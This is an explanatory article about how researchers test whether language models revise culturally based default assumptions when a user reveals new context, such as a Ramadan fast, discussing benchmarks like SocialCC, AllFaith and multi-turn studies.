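# Testing whether language models revise cultural assumptions when a user reveals new context

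## The test in outline, with an example

A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write replies to users' requests. Users rarely put everything that matters into the first message, so the model fills the gaps with assumptions about what is usual, some of them cultural. For example, it may plan an office party on the assumption that the guests drink alcohol. A small group of tests, most of them from 2025 and 2026, check whether the model revises its advice when the user then mentions a religious rule, a community or a local practice that the first reply did not allow for.

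Researchers usually call the model under test the *assistant*. In full, the test has four steps:

1. The user sends an underspecified request, which is one that leaves out details a good answer depends on.
2. The assistant answers anyway, and its answer rests on a *default assumption*: a cultural premise that the user never stated.
3. The user makes a *disclosure*, a message that comes after the first answer and brings in cultural information bearing on the request.
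4. The assistant replies again, once or over several turns, and the testers score these later replies.

*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test along these lines. The assistant earns credit for revising its assumptions, asking a question it needs answered, or accommodating the new information in some other way. Several of the benchmarks closest to this proposal supply the cultural information at the start, rather than partway through the conversation, and score a single answer.

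### A team dinner

In an invented example, a user asks for a team dinner plan and gives only the size of the group. The assistant proposes a 6 pm start, a toast with wine, and steak as the main course. The user then writes that several guests are fasting for Ramadan and that the caterer's halal certificate covers only the chicken, but does not say which parts of the plan are now wrong. The wine and steak are wrong for the fasting guests, and the start time may also be wrong.

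The start time depends on sunset. During Ramadan, Muslims who fast take no food or drink from dawn until sunset, when they break the fast with a meal called iftar (NHS Employers, *Access guidance to support your workforce during Ramadan*, 2026). *Ramadan For Employers* (2026), a guide from the British Muslim organisation MEND, advises against evening social events because they can keep staff from breaking the fast on time. Whether 6 pm is too early varies with the place and the date. *Ramadan 2026 brings global fasting hours closer together* (Jassem, 2026) put the daily fast in major cities at 12 to 14 hours that year. In London, sunset moved from about 5.20 pm at the start of the month to about 6.10 pm at the end, so a 6 pm dinner would have fallen after sunset for the first three weeks and slightly before it in the last few days. A much later dinner could clash with evening prayers, which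 can run late into the night during Ramadan.

The wine is a problem at any hour. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, lists alcoholic drinks as unlawful in its advisory *General Guidelines for Use of the Term “Halal”* (1997). So the fasting guests need something else to toast with. It is less clear whether their colleagues can drink wine beside them. Zabihah, a guide to halal restaurants, has surveyed its users since 1998 and reports that the vast majority, though not all, are comfortable eating where other customers drink, as long as there is a halal option. A toast is probably more awkward than drinking at other tables, because everyone at the table takes part in it.

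Beef is halal only if the slaughter followed Islamic rules, so a certificate for chicken doesn't show that the steak is halal. Partial certification is common. US Halal Certification's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Consumers* explains that a certified company may have only some of its products certified, and the British chain Honest Burgers sells halal chicken but no halal beef. The kitchen could still serve steak to the other guests if it keeps the steak apart from the halal food. The Codex guidelines allow halal and non-halal food on the same premises provided they never touch, and Honest Burgers uses separate fryers and a divider on the grill. The fasting guests could also eat dishes other than chicken. The caterers at Western University in Canada count plant-based dishes, eggs, milk and fish with scales as halal if they are made without non-halal ingredients, so a wine sauce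 would rule out any of these.

A good reply might read: "That changes the plan I gave you. Six o'clock may be before sunset. If you tell me the city and the date, I'll time the meal for just after sunset, with water and dates on the table. I'd replace the wine toast with something non-alcoholic for everyone, unless you know your guests are comfortable with wine around them. I'd also make the certified chicken the main course instead of the steak, and ask the caterer whether they cook it on separate equipment."

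A poor reply might read: "Thank you for telling me, and Ramadan Mubarak to your colleagues! They will be fasting from dawn to sunset, so they'll arrive hungry. I've added halal chicken as an option. Everything else can stay as planned, starting with the toast at six." This reply is courteous, its facts about Ramadan are correct, and it changes the menu. But it keeps the wine and doesn't reconsider the start time, even though it mentions that the colleagues will fast until sunset, which puts the start time in doubt. A marker who checked only whether the assistant had acknowledged Ramadan would pass it.

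### Turning the example into a measurement

One dinner is only anecdotal evidence, so testers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of such tasks, often hundreds or thousands, to compare different models. They mark every model's replies using the same *rubric*, a written list of what a reply must and must not do. For the dinner, a rubric might require the assistant to tie the meal to sunset or ask about the date, to withdraw the wine for the fasting guests, and to stop offering them the steak.

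Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so testers often give the transcript and the rubric to another language model, the *model judge*, which assigns the scores. Another model commonly plays the user. The testers give this *simulated user* a hidden description of who it is and what it wants, and it writes each message as the conversation unfolds. A script written in advance would be cheaper, but it fails as soon as the assistant does something unexpected. If the assistant first asked about diets, for example, a scripted second message complaining about steak would make no sense.

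*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with all of these parts, covering ten regions of East and Southeast Asia. In one dialogue, the simulated user is a Malaysian Chinese father arranging a morning tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding. The assistant sees only the chat, while the judge also sees the criteria, under which the assistant fails if it misses the conflict between the family's rituals and the hotel's safety rules. In his third message, the father says the assistant has missed fire safety for the incense, and the assistant then offers advice on it. The judge gave the dialogue five out of five for helpfulness. A single score for the whole conversation can't show whether the assistant or the user spotted the problem.

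How much a pass shows depends heavily on how much the simulated user reveals. In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning under constraints with no cultural content, the simulated user reveals a lot. When a plan breaks a constraint, the user is instructed to point out exactly what is wrong and ask for a new plan. This measures whether an assistant can act on a complaint. The dinner example is harder because the user supplies only two facts, and the assistant has to work out that a fast ending at sunset is relevant to a dinner at six o'clock.

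### Why knowing the facts is not enough

Most earlier cultural benchmarks had no second turn and measured recall. CulturalBench has multiple-choice questions about everyday activities, social norms and local conventions in different regions. INCLUDE has exam-style questions in 44 languages. BLEnD covers food, family, sport and holidays across 16 regions and 13 languages. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturALL*, complain that encyclopedic trivia dominates benchmarks such as BLEnD and INCLUDE. This seems a little unfair to BLEnD, much of which covers ordinary routines. Their own benchmark uses harder, more realistic problems, but it also scores only a single answer to each question.

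The format is more of a limitation here than the choice of facts. Suppose a multiple-choice question about when Muslims break the fast in Ramadan offers noon, sunset, midnight and dawn. The assistant that wrote the poor reply above would answer correctly, because the question gives the topic, makes clear that a cultural fact matters, and lists the possible answers. In the dinner conversation, the assistant has to notice for itself that the fact matters, then apply it to a timetable it wrote before the subject came up.

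*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) gives direct evidence that models can infer a user's cultural background and still fail to use it. The researchers showed models a picture and a short conversation containing *cues*, or pieces of text that carry cultural information. For example, a user might mention buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac, then ask for the temperature of the thing in the picture. The researchers checked whether the model replied in the unit that people in the user's country would expect. When asked directly where the user came from, the best model in each family named the right country about 80 percent of the time after one cue and almost always after two. The choice of unit improved much more slowly, even though the prompt called for an answer suited to the user. Instructing the models to work out the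 user's background before answering largely closed the gap for the better ones. The study tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. None of these were the strongest models available, and larger models did better.

### Adapting and revising

The measurement-unit experiment tests *adapting*, because every cue comes before the only scored answer and the model has to fit that answer to the cues. *Revising* means changing or withdrawing advice already given because a later disclosure conflicts with it. The dinner example can test either, depending on when the user mentions the fast and the chicken certificate. The assistant has to adapt if they appear in the opening request, and revise if they come up after it has proposed wine and steak at six. Both versions require the same knowledge of Ramadan and halal food.

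The second version differs from the first because the faulty plan is part of the conversation. A language model writes each reply from the whole exchange, including its own earlier messages, and there is good evidence from outside the cultural field that those messages make later replies worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving math problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. Across 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, average performance was 90 percent with the full instruction at the start and 65 percent when it arrived in pieces. The researchers traced part of the loss to models that guessed at missing details, produced a complete solution too early and then relied on it. Those models are now old, but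 *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models still show the gap.

A drop like that could have other causes, such as the length of the conversation. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, isolated the role of the model's earlier replies. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, solved 90.2 percent of math problems stated in one message and 65.9 percent when the same information came over several turns. In a separate experiment, they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length. The model's predictions for the final answer then moved closer to those it makes when it reads everything at once. The user's messages were unchanged, so the shift came from removing what the model had said.

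This result comes from one small model, and math problems, unlike dinner plans, have a single right answer. Still, it is reason enough not to treat a score for adapting as a score for revising. Revising seems harder, and the experiments on piecemeal instructions support that guess. But a user who replies to the first answer by saying that guests are fasting has put that fact in the most prominent place in the conversation, whereas a passing mention of a French shop is easy to overlook. An assistant could plausibly miss the passing mention and still respond well to the correction.

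## Cultural competence: knowledge, behaviour or change over a conversation

Researchers usually call the ability behind these tests *cultural competence*, but they don't agree on what it is. In *CCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of health questions, it means responding to norms that the user only hints at, which a model can do in a single answer. Nejadgholi and colleagues reviewed recent tests of language models and found researchers using "awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" interchangeably, sometimes within one paper. A high score could then mean that a model knows many customs, or only that it is polite about them, and a model could do either without changing its advice when it learns something about the user.

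### Three levels of ability

Their remedy is a taxonomy with three levels:

- *Cultural awareness* is whether the model knows. It gets customs right, invents none, and doesn't merge distinct groups into one.
- *Cultural sensitivity* is how the model frames what it knows. Its first reply treats a difference with respect and doesn't take one culture as the normal one.
- *Cultural competence* is whether the model can adapt as the interaction evolves, which includes correcting what it wrote earlier.

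They illustrate the levels with a chatbot for schools. A user asks why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment. An aware model accurately describes the practices and the reasoning behind them, and a sensitive one does so without moralising. The user then adds that people in their own community rely heavily on herbal remedies and rituals, and some worry that modern medicine dismisses these. A competent model adjusts its tone and framing to the user's perspective, mediates between the two views of healing, and corrects any wrong assumptions in its first answer, while staying accurate.

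The user's second message is a disclosure, but this example is a weaker test of revision than the Ramadan dinner. The first answer is an explanation rather than a plan, so a model that explained things well has little to withdraw. Unlike in the dinner example, a model could also please the user by overstating what herbs can cure, so a rubric would have to check medical accuracy as well as tone.

Nejadgholi and colleagues propose a test in which the user discloses new context after the model's first answer. They suggest checking whether the model refers explicitly to the new information, repairs earlier generic or ethnocentric framing without further prompting, and stays respectful. Unprompted repair is the most useful of these checks for measuring revision, because the model gets no credit for correcting a fault that the user had to point out. An explicit reference is weak evidence of revision,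 as the poor reply about the dinner showed. The paper reports no results for any model.

### Adapting models of human skill

The three levels come from taking apart three older models of how people deal with cultural difference.

The oldest is the Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity, which the communication scholar Milton Bennett proposed in 1986. It has six stages. People in *denial* don't recognise cultural differences, people in *defence* see them as a threat and their own culture as superior, and people in *minimisation* play them down because they assume everyone is alike underneath. People in *acceptance* recognise and value the differences, people in *adaptation* can shift their perspective and behaviour, and people in *integration* have made several cultural perspectives part of their identity.

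Christopher Earley and Soon Ang published their model of *cultural intelligence* in 2003 in response to costly failures in foreign postings. It combines the motivation to deal with other cultures, knowledge of them, *metacognition* (planning and monitoring one's own thinking) and behaviour.

The last is a process model by Darla Deardorff, an American researcher in higher education. For *A model of intercultural competence and its implications* (2006), she had 20 experts propose and rate definitions over several rounds until at least 80 percent agreed on the key characteristics. In her model, attitudes such as respect and curiosity support knowledge and skills. These lead to internal outcomes such as flexibility and empathy, then to effective and appropriate behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

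Nejadgholi and colleagues went through each model and kept only what can show up in text.

| Human model | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett's stages | The stages, as ways of talking about difference | The worldviews behind them |
| Cultural intelligence | Knowledge, metacognition, behaviour | Motivation |
| Deardorff's process model | Knowledge, skills, external behaviour | Attitudes, internal outcomes |

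Denial, for example, became a sentence such as "people everywhere are basically the same". They then regrouped what was left into awareness, sensitivity and competence. Awareness covers the knowledge components. Sensitivity covers Bennett's stages, apart from adaptation, and Deardorff's emphasis on appropriateness. Competence covers metacognition, adaptive behaviour and interactional skills.

They give two reasons for dropping motives and attitudes. First, the human models describe human experience, so applying them directly would imply that a language model has an inner life. Second, they cite studies in which language models show no stable moral stance, which makes it doubtful that there is a lasting attitude to measure.

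Bennett would probably object to this use of his stages. He wrote in 1986 that intercultural sensitivity "demands new awareness and attitudes" and not only new skills. His 2017 encyclopedia entry, *Development model of intercultural sensitivity*, treats the stages as increasingly complex ways of perceiving other people. On that view, a respectful paragraph from a chatbot isn't evidence of any stage. But the user sees only the paragraph, which can help or offend whether or not any such perception produced it.

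The exclusion is also less drastic than it sounds, because people who assess humans often infer attitudes from behaviour. The *Intercultural Knowledge and Competence VALUE Rubric* of the Association of American Colleges and Universities, which draws on Bennett and Deardorff, lists curiosity as an attitude but scores it largely on the questions students ask, from simple ones to complex ones that they then try to answer. A tester can score an assistant's questions in the same way without deciding whether it is curious.

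A trait gives a reason to generalise, since an open-minded person will probably behave well in the next conversation too. The taxonomy loses this reason because Nejadgholi and colleagues define a capability as behaviour in a particular interaction, not as a trait of the model. Passing the Ramadan dinner test is therefore no evidence, by itself, that a model would handle a Hindu wedding well. A benchmark has to supply that evidence with many varied conversations.

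Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the human models. The models come from workplaces, education and life abroad, where the person being assessed is an outsider to the culture, but many chatbot users want help within their own culture. The Malaysian father planning his child's tea ceremony, for example, knows the ritual but has trouble fitting it into a hotel.

### Whether competence needs several turns

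According to Nejadgholi and colleagues, evaluating competence "can only be achieved through multi-turn simulations and user-in-the-loop studies", meaning studies with real people. They don't set out the argument step by step, but it seems to run like this:

1. Competence is the ability to adapt as an interaction unfolds and new cues appear.
2. The only evidence of it in a model is the language that the model produces in a particular interaction.
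3. To see the model adapt, a tester must compare what it wrote before a new cue with what it wrote afterwards.
4. A single-turn test produces one reply, which leaves nothing to compare.

Nejadgholi and colleagues' argument depends mostly on their definition of competence, and other definitions don't mention change over time. Deardorff's is the ability to communicate effectively and appropriately in intercultural situations. Griffith (2016), in *Assessing Intercultural Competence in Higher Education*, uses one from Earley and Peterson, the capability to gather, interpret and act on unfamiliar cues across cultural settings. An assistant could meet either definition in its first reply to a message that mentioned Ramadan. There is a good practical reason to add change over time, since users do mention things late and neither awareness nor sensitivity covers that. But adding it is a choice about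 what to measure, and once Nejadgholi and colleagues make that choice, their conclusion nearly follows by definition.

Testers of commercial chatbots often see only the text the model produces, so relying on that text makes sense. With an open model, researchers can also read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, as Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) did with a small Llama model in *Meta-Cultural Competence*.

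A tester does have to compare replies, but the two replies don't have to come from one conversation. The tester can send the same request twice, once with a cue and once without. Comparing the answers isolates the effect of the cue, which is enough to measure adapting. It can't measure revising, because neither answer has to deal with a faulty plan that the model wrote earlier.

A single reply also gives evaluators something to assess, because it can contain a question. Nejadgholi and colleagues themselves describe obtaining missing information before a final answer as an important and understudied skill. An assistant that asks about diets before it plans the dinner shows some of that skill in its first message. Another turn is needed only to test whether it uses the answer.

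So the argument works for revision, which needs at least two assistant replies with a disclosure between them, but not for everything that people reasonably call competence. Even a conversation with several turns may not test revision. The prompt that illustrates the taxonomy begins "I am from Japan", so the cue comes before the first answer, however long the conversation is. Nejadgholi and colleagues' list of existing tests of competence includes SocialCC, which has many turns, and *NormGenesis* (2025), which includes dialogues where a speaker breaks a norm and then repairs the damage. It also includes Nunchi-Bench, although they write that researchers "could" extend its scenario-based prompts to several turns, so by their own rule it doesn't yet test competence.

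### SocialCC

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,060 manually written scenarios covering 60 countries. Each has two pieces of cultural information. One is a rule of etiquette or an important date from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on national customs. The other is a value from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, on which more than 80 percent of a country's respondents agreed.

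Two language models play characters from different countries, who usually have to settle something that affects a third person. The model under test is the *protagonist*, and has a goal such as agreeing on a work schedule. The other is the *antagonist*, which also has the cultural information and instructions to cause a conflict with it. In the main example, Jim from Thailand, Sasha from Morocco and Mary from the Netherlands must finish a project by the end of April. The model under test plays Sasha, and the conversation with Jim has three steps:

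1. **Provoking a conflict.** Jim suggests working on 27 April, which is King's Day, a Dutch national holiday. Sasha scores a point for noticing the problem without help. Wu and colleagues call this cultural awareness, although it is closer to initiative than to the knowledge that Nejadgholi and colleagues mean by the word.
2. **Questioning it.** If Sasha accepts the plan, or objects for some unrelated reason, Jim asks whether others might find it unacceptable, without giving the cultural fact. Sasha scores a point for naming the right custom.
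3. **Eliciting behaviour.** Jim proposes that everyone work overtime on the holiday, which conflicts with the importance that Dutch respondents place on leisure. Sasha scores a point for naming that value, and between 0 and 3 for reaching the goal without causing a conflict.

GPT-4o judged the dialogues, and agreed with human annotators on 84 to 92 percent of a sample, depending on the score. The abstract mentions eight models, but the results cover 14, all from 2023 to spring 2025:

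| Model | Noticed the conflict (%) | Named the custom (%) | Named the value (%) | Mean behaviour score (0–3) | Behaviour score of 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 2.16 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68 | 53 | 41 | 2.04 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 45 | 41 | 2.02 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 61 | 31 | 1.98 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 | 45 | 29 | 1.98 | 49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37 | 50 | 37 | 1.96 | 49 |
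| Phi-4 | 36 | 46 | 29 | 1.87 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 20 | 24 | 1.87 | 43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 45 | 35 | 1.87 | 44 |
| Qwen2 72B | 29 | 44 | 24 | 1.83 | 42 |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 44 | 24 | 1.79 | 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 22 | 22 | 21 | 1.69 | 34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 | 18 | 23 | 1.64 | 32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16 | 16 | 14 | 1.63 | 32 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that these models store much more cultural knowledge than they can apply. The best evidence comes from GPT-4o, which named more customs than any other model but noticed fewer than half of the conflicts. In one dialogue, it agrees to a barbecue pork buffet for a group that includes a Saudi colleague. It mentions that people in Saudi Arabia generally avoid pork only after the antagonist asks whether anything about the buffet might be inappropriate.

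Nine of the 14 models named customs more often than they detected conflicts. The other five, including GPT-4.1 and both Llama 3.1 models, detected conflicts more often. The Llama 70B model correctly rejected chrysanthemums for a Dutch hospital patient, but it cited their association with death in Chinese culture instead of a Dutch custom.

The evidence for a gap between knowledge and *behaviour* is much weaker. The behaviour score concerns the value in the last step, so the natural comparison is with how often a model named the value, not how often it named the custom. Every model earned the top behaviour score more often than it named the value, which reverses the gap. This is possible because a model can respect Mary's free time without mentioning Dutch values.

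The behaviour scale is also defined inconsistently. In the main text, a score of 1 means that the model pursued its goal and ignored the others' norms, and a score of 2 means that it respected the norms at the expense of the goal. The printed instructions to the judge reverse these definitions. The discrepancy matters because nearly every dialogue scored 1 or 3. GPT-4.1 scored 1 in 42 percent of dialogues. Under the main text's definition, it caused a conflict in all of those, but under the judge's instructions, it respected the value and didn't finish the task. If the judge followed its instructions, GPT-4.1 acted in line with the cultural value in more than 99 percent of dialogues, which is hard to believe. The behaviour scores are best left aside until someone resolves this.

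Even with a sound scale, SocialCC would test whether a model adapts to a cultural background it already knows, rather than whether it revises an assumption. The protagonist's prompt gives every character's nationality before the conversation starts, so no character reveals their background later. Sasha knows from the start that Mary is Dutch and has to work out that this affects the schedule.

Some dialogues do include something close to a disclosure. If the protagonist still hasn't seen the problem after the antagonist's hint, the antagonist has instructions to state the cultural fact outright. In one dialogue, GPT-4o agrees to take purple orchids to a Brazilian friend in hospital. After the hint it sticks with the orchids, although it offers to consider something else to be safe. The antagonist then explains that Brazilians associate purple orchids with mourning and suggests sunflowers,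 and GPT-4o replies that sunflowers sound perfect. GPT-4o changed its answer in response to late information, but it only had to agree twice, because the antagonist proposed both flowers. None of the scores records the change.

### Coping with an unfamiliar culture

Saha and colleagues think tests of particular customs measure the wrong ability. There are too many cultures to cover, and cultures change, so a model will always encounter some it has little information about. They would rather measure *meta-cultural competence*, the ability to recognise that a culture is unfamiliar and learn about it quickly. The term comes from the linguist Farzad Sharifian. In *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, Saha points out that people don't know everything about all cultures either, but somehow manage.

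Saha and colleagues make the case by extending a thought experiment from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without understanding them. Saha and colleagues add more pairs of friends, each with its own habits of conversation. The octopus can imitate the pairs it has listened to, but then a new pair arrives. If it kept using the old patterns, the newcomers would soon find their friend incoherent. It would do better to notice that the pattern is new, keep the conversation going, and learn from as few messages as possible.

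For a language model, this ability has two parts. *Variational awareness* is a sense of how much the answer to a question varies between cultures. *Explication and negotiation* means stating what the model understands and where its knowledge may have gaps, then efficiently getting the information it needs from the user.

Saha and colleagues tried out a measure of variational awareness. People drive on the right in about two-thirds of countries, so a model should be unsure which side people drive on until it learns the country. The standard measure of such uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. For each question and each country $c$, they calculated

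$$\Delta_c = H(\text{no country named}) - H(c\text{ named}), \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $i$. If naming the country makes the model more certain, $\Delta_c$ is positive.

They put 25 questions about everyday matters such as food, colours and driving to Llama 3.1 8B, with and without the names of five countries. Naming the country made the model more certain on only 48 percent of questions for the United States and India, 40 percent for China and Kenya, and 24 percent for Iran. On average, certainty rose only for the United States. This is a small demonstration on a small, old model, whose accuracy was low, at 36 to 48 percent. But measuring certainty could help in designing tests of revision. A model that is sure of its answer when no country has been named is making a default assumption, so testers could use the measure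 to find requests likely to produce one.

The experiment compares separate prompts, so it concerns adapting. Explication and negotiation are closer to what a model needs to do when a user reveals context late. Suppose the user in the dinner example had mentioned a fast that the assistant knew nothing about. A good reply would ask when the guests can eat and what they avoid, then adjust the plan. Nejadgholi and colleagues would also give credit for that, as a necessary clarification. Saha and colleagues leave open how to test it, and note that developers design chatbots to be agreeable and seldom give them ways to detect their own limits.

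Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, also treat recognising variation as a separate ability. Their Google Research framework starts with *cultural sensing*, noticing that culture matters to a request. The next steps are *cultural scoping*, working out which culture is relevant, and then *cultural fluency*, giving an answer that is accurate, varied and appropriate. If a user asks for the best way to disagree with a boss in a meeting, the ideal assistant asks for context, because direct debate may suit a Dutch office while a private word may suit a Japanese one.

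The framework breaks these capabilities into 11 example indicators, such as factual accuracy and stereotype avoidance, and would combine them differently for different purposes. For instance, a developer launching a product in one country might care little about global diversity. Dev and colleagues argue that a single overall score often fails to capture cultural intelligence, and they report no scores for any model.

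Their definition allows for disclosures, since it lists conversation history among the cues a model can use for scoping. But each of the 11 example indicators is probed with a single prompt, so an assistant could do well on all of them without ever facing a user who contradicted its first answer. The taxonomy *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities (2026)* comes closer to covering this situation, at least in its definition of cultural competence, which includes identifying and questioning one's own cultural assumptions and adjusting communication in real time.

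### Learning within and between conversations

Two recent projects make change central to the definition. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, describe cultural adaptation as continuous belief revision. Their system, DyCAC, represents the other speaker's cultural style as a weighted mixture of country profiles and adjusts the weights every turn. It also keeps a memory in which it can add an assumption, revise one or retract one that the conversation has contradicted. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the overall score on SOTOPIA, a general test of social skill, from 3.56 to 3.80. DyCAC revises its picture of the other speaker, but SOTOPIA doesn't measure whether it also corrects earlier advice based on the old picture.

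Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*. They object that multi-turn tests, including SocialCC, treat models as fixed and measure immediate compliance, whereas people learn norms by encountering them repeatedly. In their simulation, the model under test makes a request of a character whose culture it must infer. The character grants the request only if the model follows an unstated norm, such as presenting a business card with both hands. A judge then gives the model a reputation score of −1, 0 or 1, and the same scenario repeats.

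Liu and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The most effective aid was a memory in which the model, after each session, wrote down the norms it had inferred from the transcript and the score. It raised the average score of the best model, Gemma4-E4B, from 0.13 to 0.34. Most of the learning came between the first and second sessions. The gain was smaller on new scenarios, at 0.12 points for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B, the two models tested on them. A memory adapted from the work of Dai and colleagues, which updates at every turn, helped the Gemma and Qwen models less and the Llama models not at all.

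This kind of learning matters most for assistants that remember users from one chat to the next. Someone who mentions a Ramadan fast halfway through planning a dinner needs the plan fixed in that conversation, and doesn't give the assistant reputation scores. But one result may still apply in that setting. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger and smaller models inferred norms that were about equally close to the real ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that differences in performance came from acting on the norms rather than inferring them. The Gemma scores fit this conclusion well. With the memory of inferred norms, the larger model averaged 0.34 and the smaller one 0.16. The two Qwen models scored about the same, at 0.01 for the larger and 0.05 for the smaller.

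## The assumption in the first answer

The dinner plan relied on default assumptions, such as "the guests drink alcohol". A default assumption is a cultural premise that nothing in the request supports and that would require part of the answer to change if it were false. To check the last condition, testers write the premise as a sentence, suppose the opposite, and reread the answer. If the guests don't drink, the wine toast no longer works, so the answer relied on the premise.

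A *factual error* differs from a cultural assumption because it is wrong whoever the user is. Wine at dinner suits many teams, but an assistant that says the Ramadan fast ends at noon is wrong no matter who the guests are.

A *stated guess* relies on the same kind of assumption as a default, but the assumption is explicit, as in "I've assumed everyone drinks, so tell me if that's wrong." The plan may be identical, but the user now knows what to correct, which makes the next turn easier. Testers should therefore count stated guesses separately from silent defaults.

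A *harmless convention*, such as writing "6 pm" instead of "18:00", is also cultural, but no advice depends on it. Conventions can stop being harmless, though. For example, an American guest would read 03/04 on an invitation as 4 March, while a British guest would read it as 3 April.

### Hard cases

Some first answers list options for several cultures, such as wine for teams that drink and sparkling juice for teams that don't. Laban and colleagues, who sorted model replies into seven kinds for their multi-turn experiments, call this *hedging*. Such a reply contains no default about alcohol, but both options could still start at six and centre on steak, so testers have to check each premise separately. Layout also matters, because if the reply sets out a full plan with wine and adds a line about non-drinkers at the end, a user who follows the plan gets the default.

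If the first answer only asks about diets, it contains no assumption to revise. But a question can also contain an assumption. "Red or white for the toast?" assumes as much as the original plan did, because it takes for granted that the guests drink wine. If the assistant asks a question but also gives a complete plan in the same message, the plan counts like any other.

Default assumptions may also happen to be correct. If the whole team drinks, eats steak and is free at six, the plan is good, but the assistant still made default assumptions because it had no evidence for them. Testers can't tell from one conversation whether the assistant used good judgement or was lucky. They can find out by sending the same request on behalf of users with different backgrounds, because a fixed default will suit some of them and fail others.

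A test can also fail when the new context only confirms what the model already assumed. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) examines whether models can tell that a request is incomplete. Eight annotators checked 504 generated conversations for the paper and found a systematic fault in which some of the details listed as necessary only confirmed the default. The cultural equivalent would be a user who adds, "Everyone drinks, by the way." The assistant then has nothing to revise and should leave the plan unchanged.

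### How often answers leave out religion

A model may answer by default as though religion had no bearing on the user's problem. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, measured how often models do this. The team, mostly from religious universities in the United States, built a benchmark called AllFaith from 150 everyday ethical questions that don't mention religion, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. Most of the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest came from the researchers and their partners in faith communities.

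The researchers asked 27 models each question once, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model judge rated the answers from 0, for no reference to religion, to 4, for an answer that religion dominated. The researchers then reduced the ratings to 0 or 1, so an answer with a single mention of prayer or a rabbi scored 1. The mean was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. Most models scored close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20 was a notable exception.

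That figure applies to these 150 questions, not to advice in general. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The typical rating was about 3 out of 5, or "maybe". The researchers then kept the questions where the survey and the models' answers differed most, which lowers the benchmark score by design.

The judging also looks uneven. Wingate and colleagues print GPT-5.4's advice to someone who regrets a year of mistakes as an example of silence on religion, but the advice suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", which the rubric would seem to credit. They also contradict themselves about grief, placing it among the higher-scoring topics in their results and among the lowest in their discussion. Their claim that models save religion for abstract questions is therefore hard to rely on.

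An answer that leaves religion out doesn't always rest on a default assumption. GPT-5.4 also advised the user to apologise to the people they had hurt, which is still good advice for a devout Catholic, though they might find the answer incomplete. Advice to settle a quarrel over a beer would rest on a default assumption, because it fails for anyone who avoids alcohol.

AllFaith scores single answers to requests without cues, so it doesn't test whether models adapt or revise their answers. Wingate and colleagues recommend that assistants neither assume that a user is religious nor ignore the possibility. An assistant could mention religious support as one option, or ask whether the user wants it. The health benchmark *CCBENCH* gets closer to measuring defaults, because one of its conditions records what models answer when a request has no cultural cue.

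### Why an early assumption may persist

Default assumptions matter mainly because models often keep them after the user supplies the missing fact. The best-known evidence comes from Laban and colleagues, who split instructions across several messages. One of their math problems opens by asking how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers "three hours" before the message about melting has assumed that no snowballs melt.

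The simulated user kept revealing pieces until the model solved the task or no pieces remained. The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, tool calls, captions for data tables, and summaries with citations, and solving math problems. All 15 models did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. Averaged over models and tasks, they lost 39 percent of the score they had earned from the full instruction. This is a relative loss, so it isn't the same measure as the fall from 90 to 65 percent.

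Rewording can't explain much of the loss, because models kept 95 percent of their performance when they received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the instruction over two messages was enough to lower performance. A test with one request and one disclosure also uses two messages.

Laban and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that models rely on their own premature solutions:

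- On the code and math tasks, conversations in which the first attempt came in the first fifth of the exchange scored 30.9 on average. Those in which it came in the last fifth scored 64.4.
- Solutions grew with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27 percent longer than correct programs written from a full instruction, which suggests that models were adding to old attempts instead of replacing them.
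- Translation showed no such loss. Each message supplied more sentences to translate, and new sentences rarely affect the translation of old ones.

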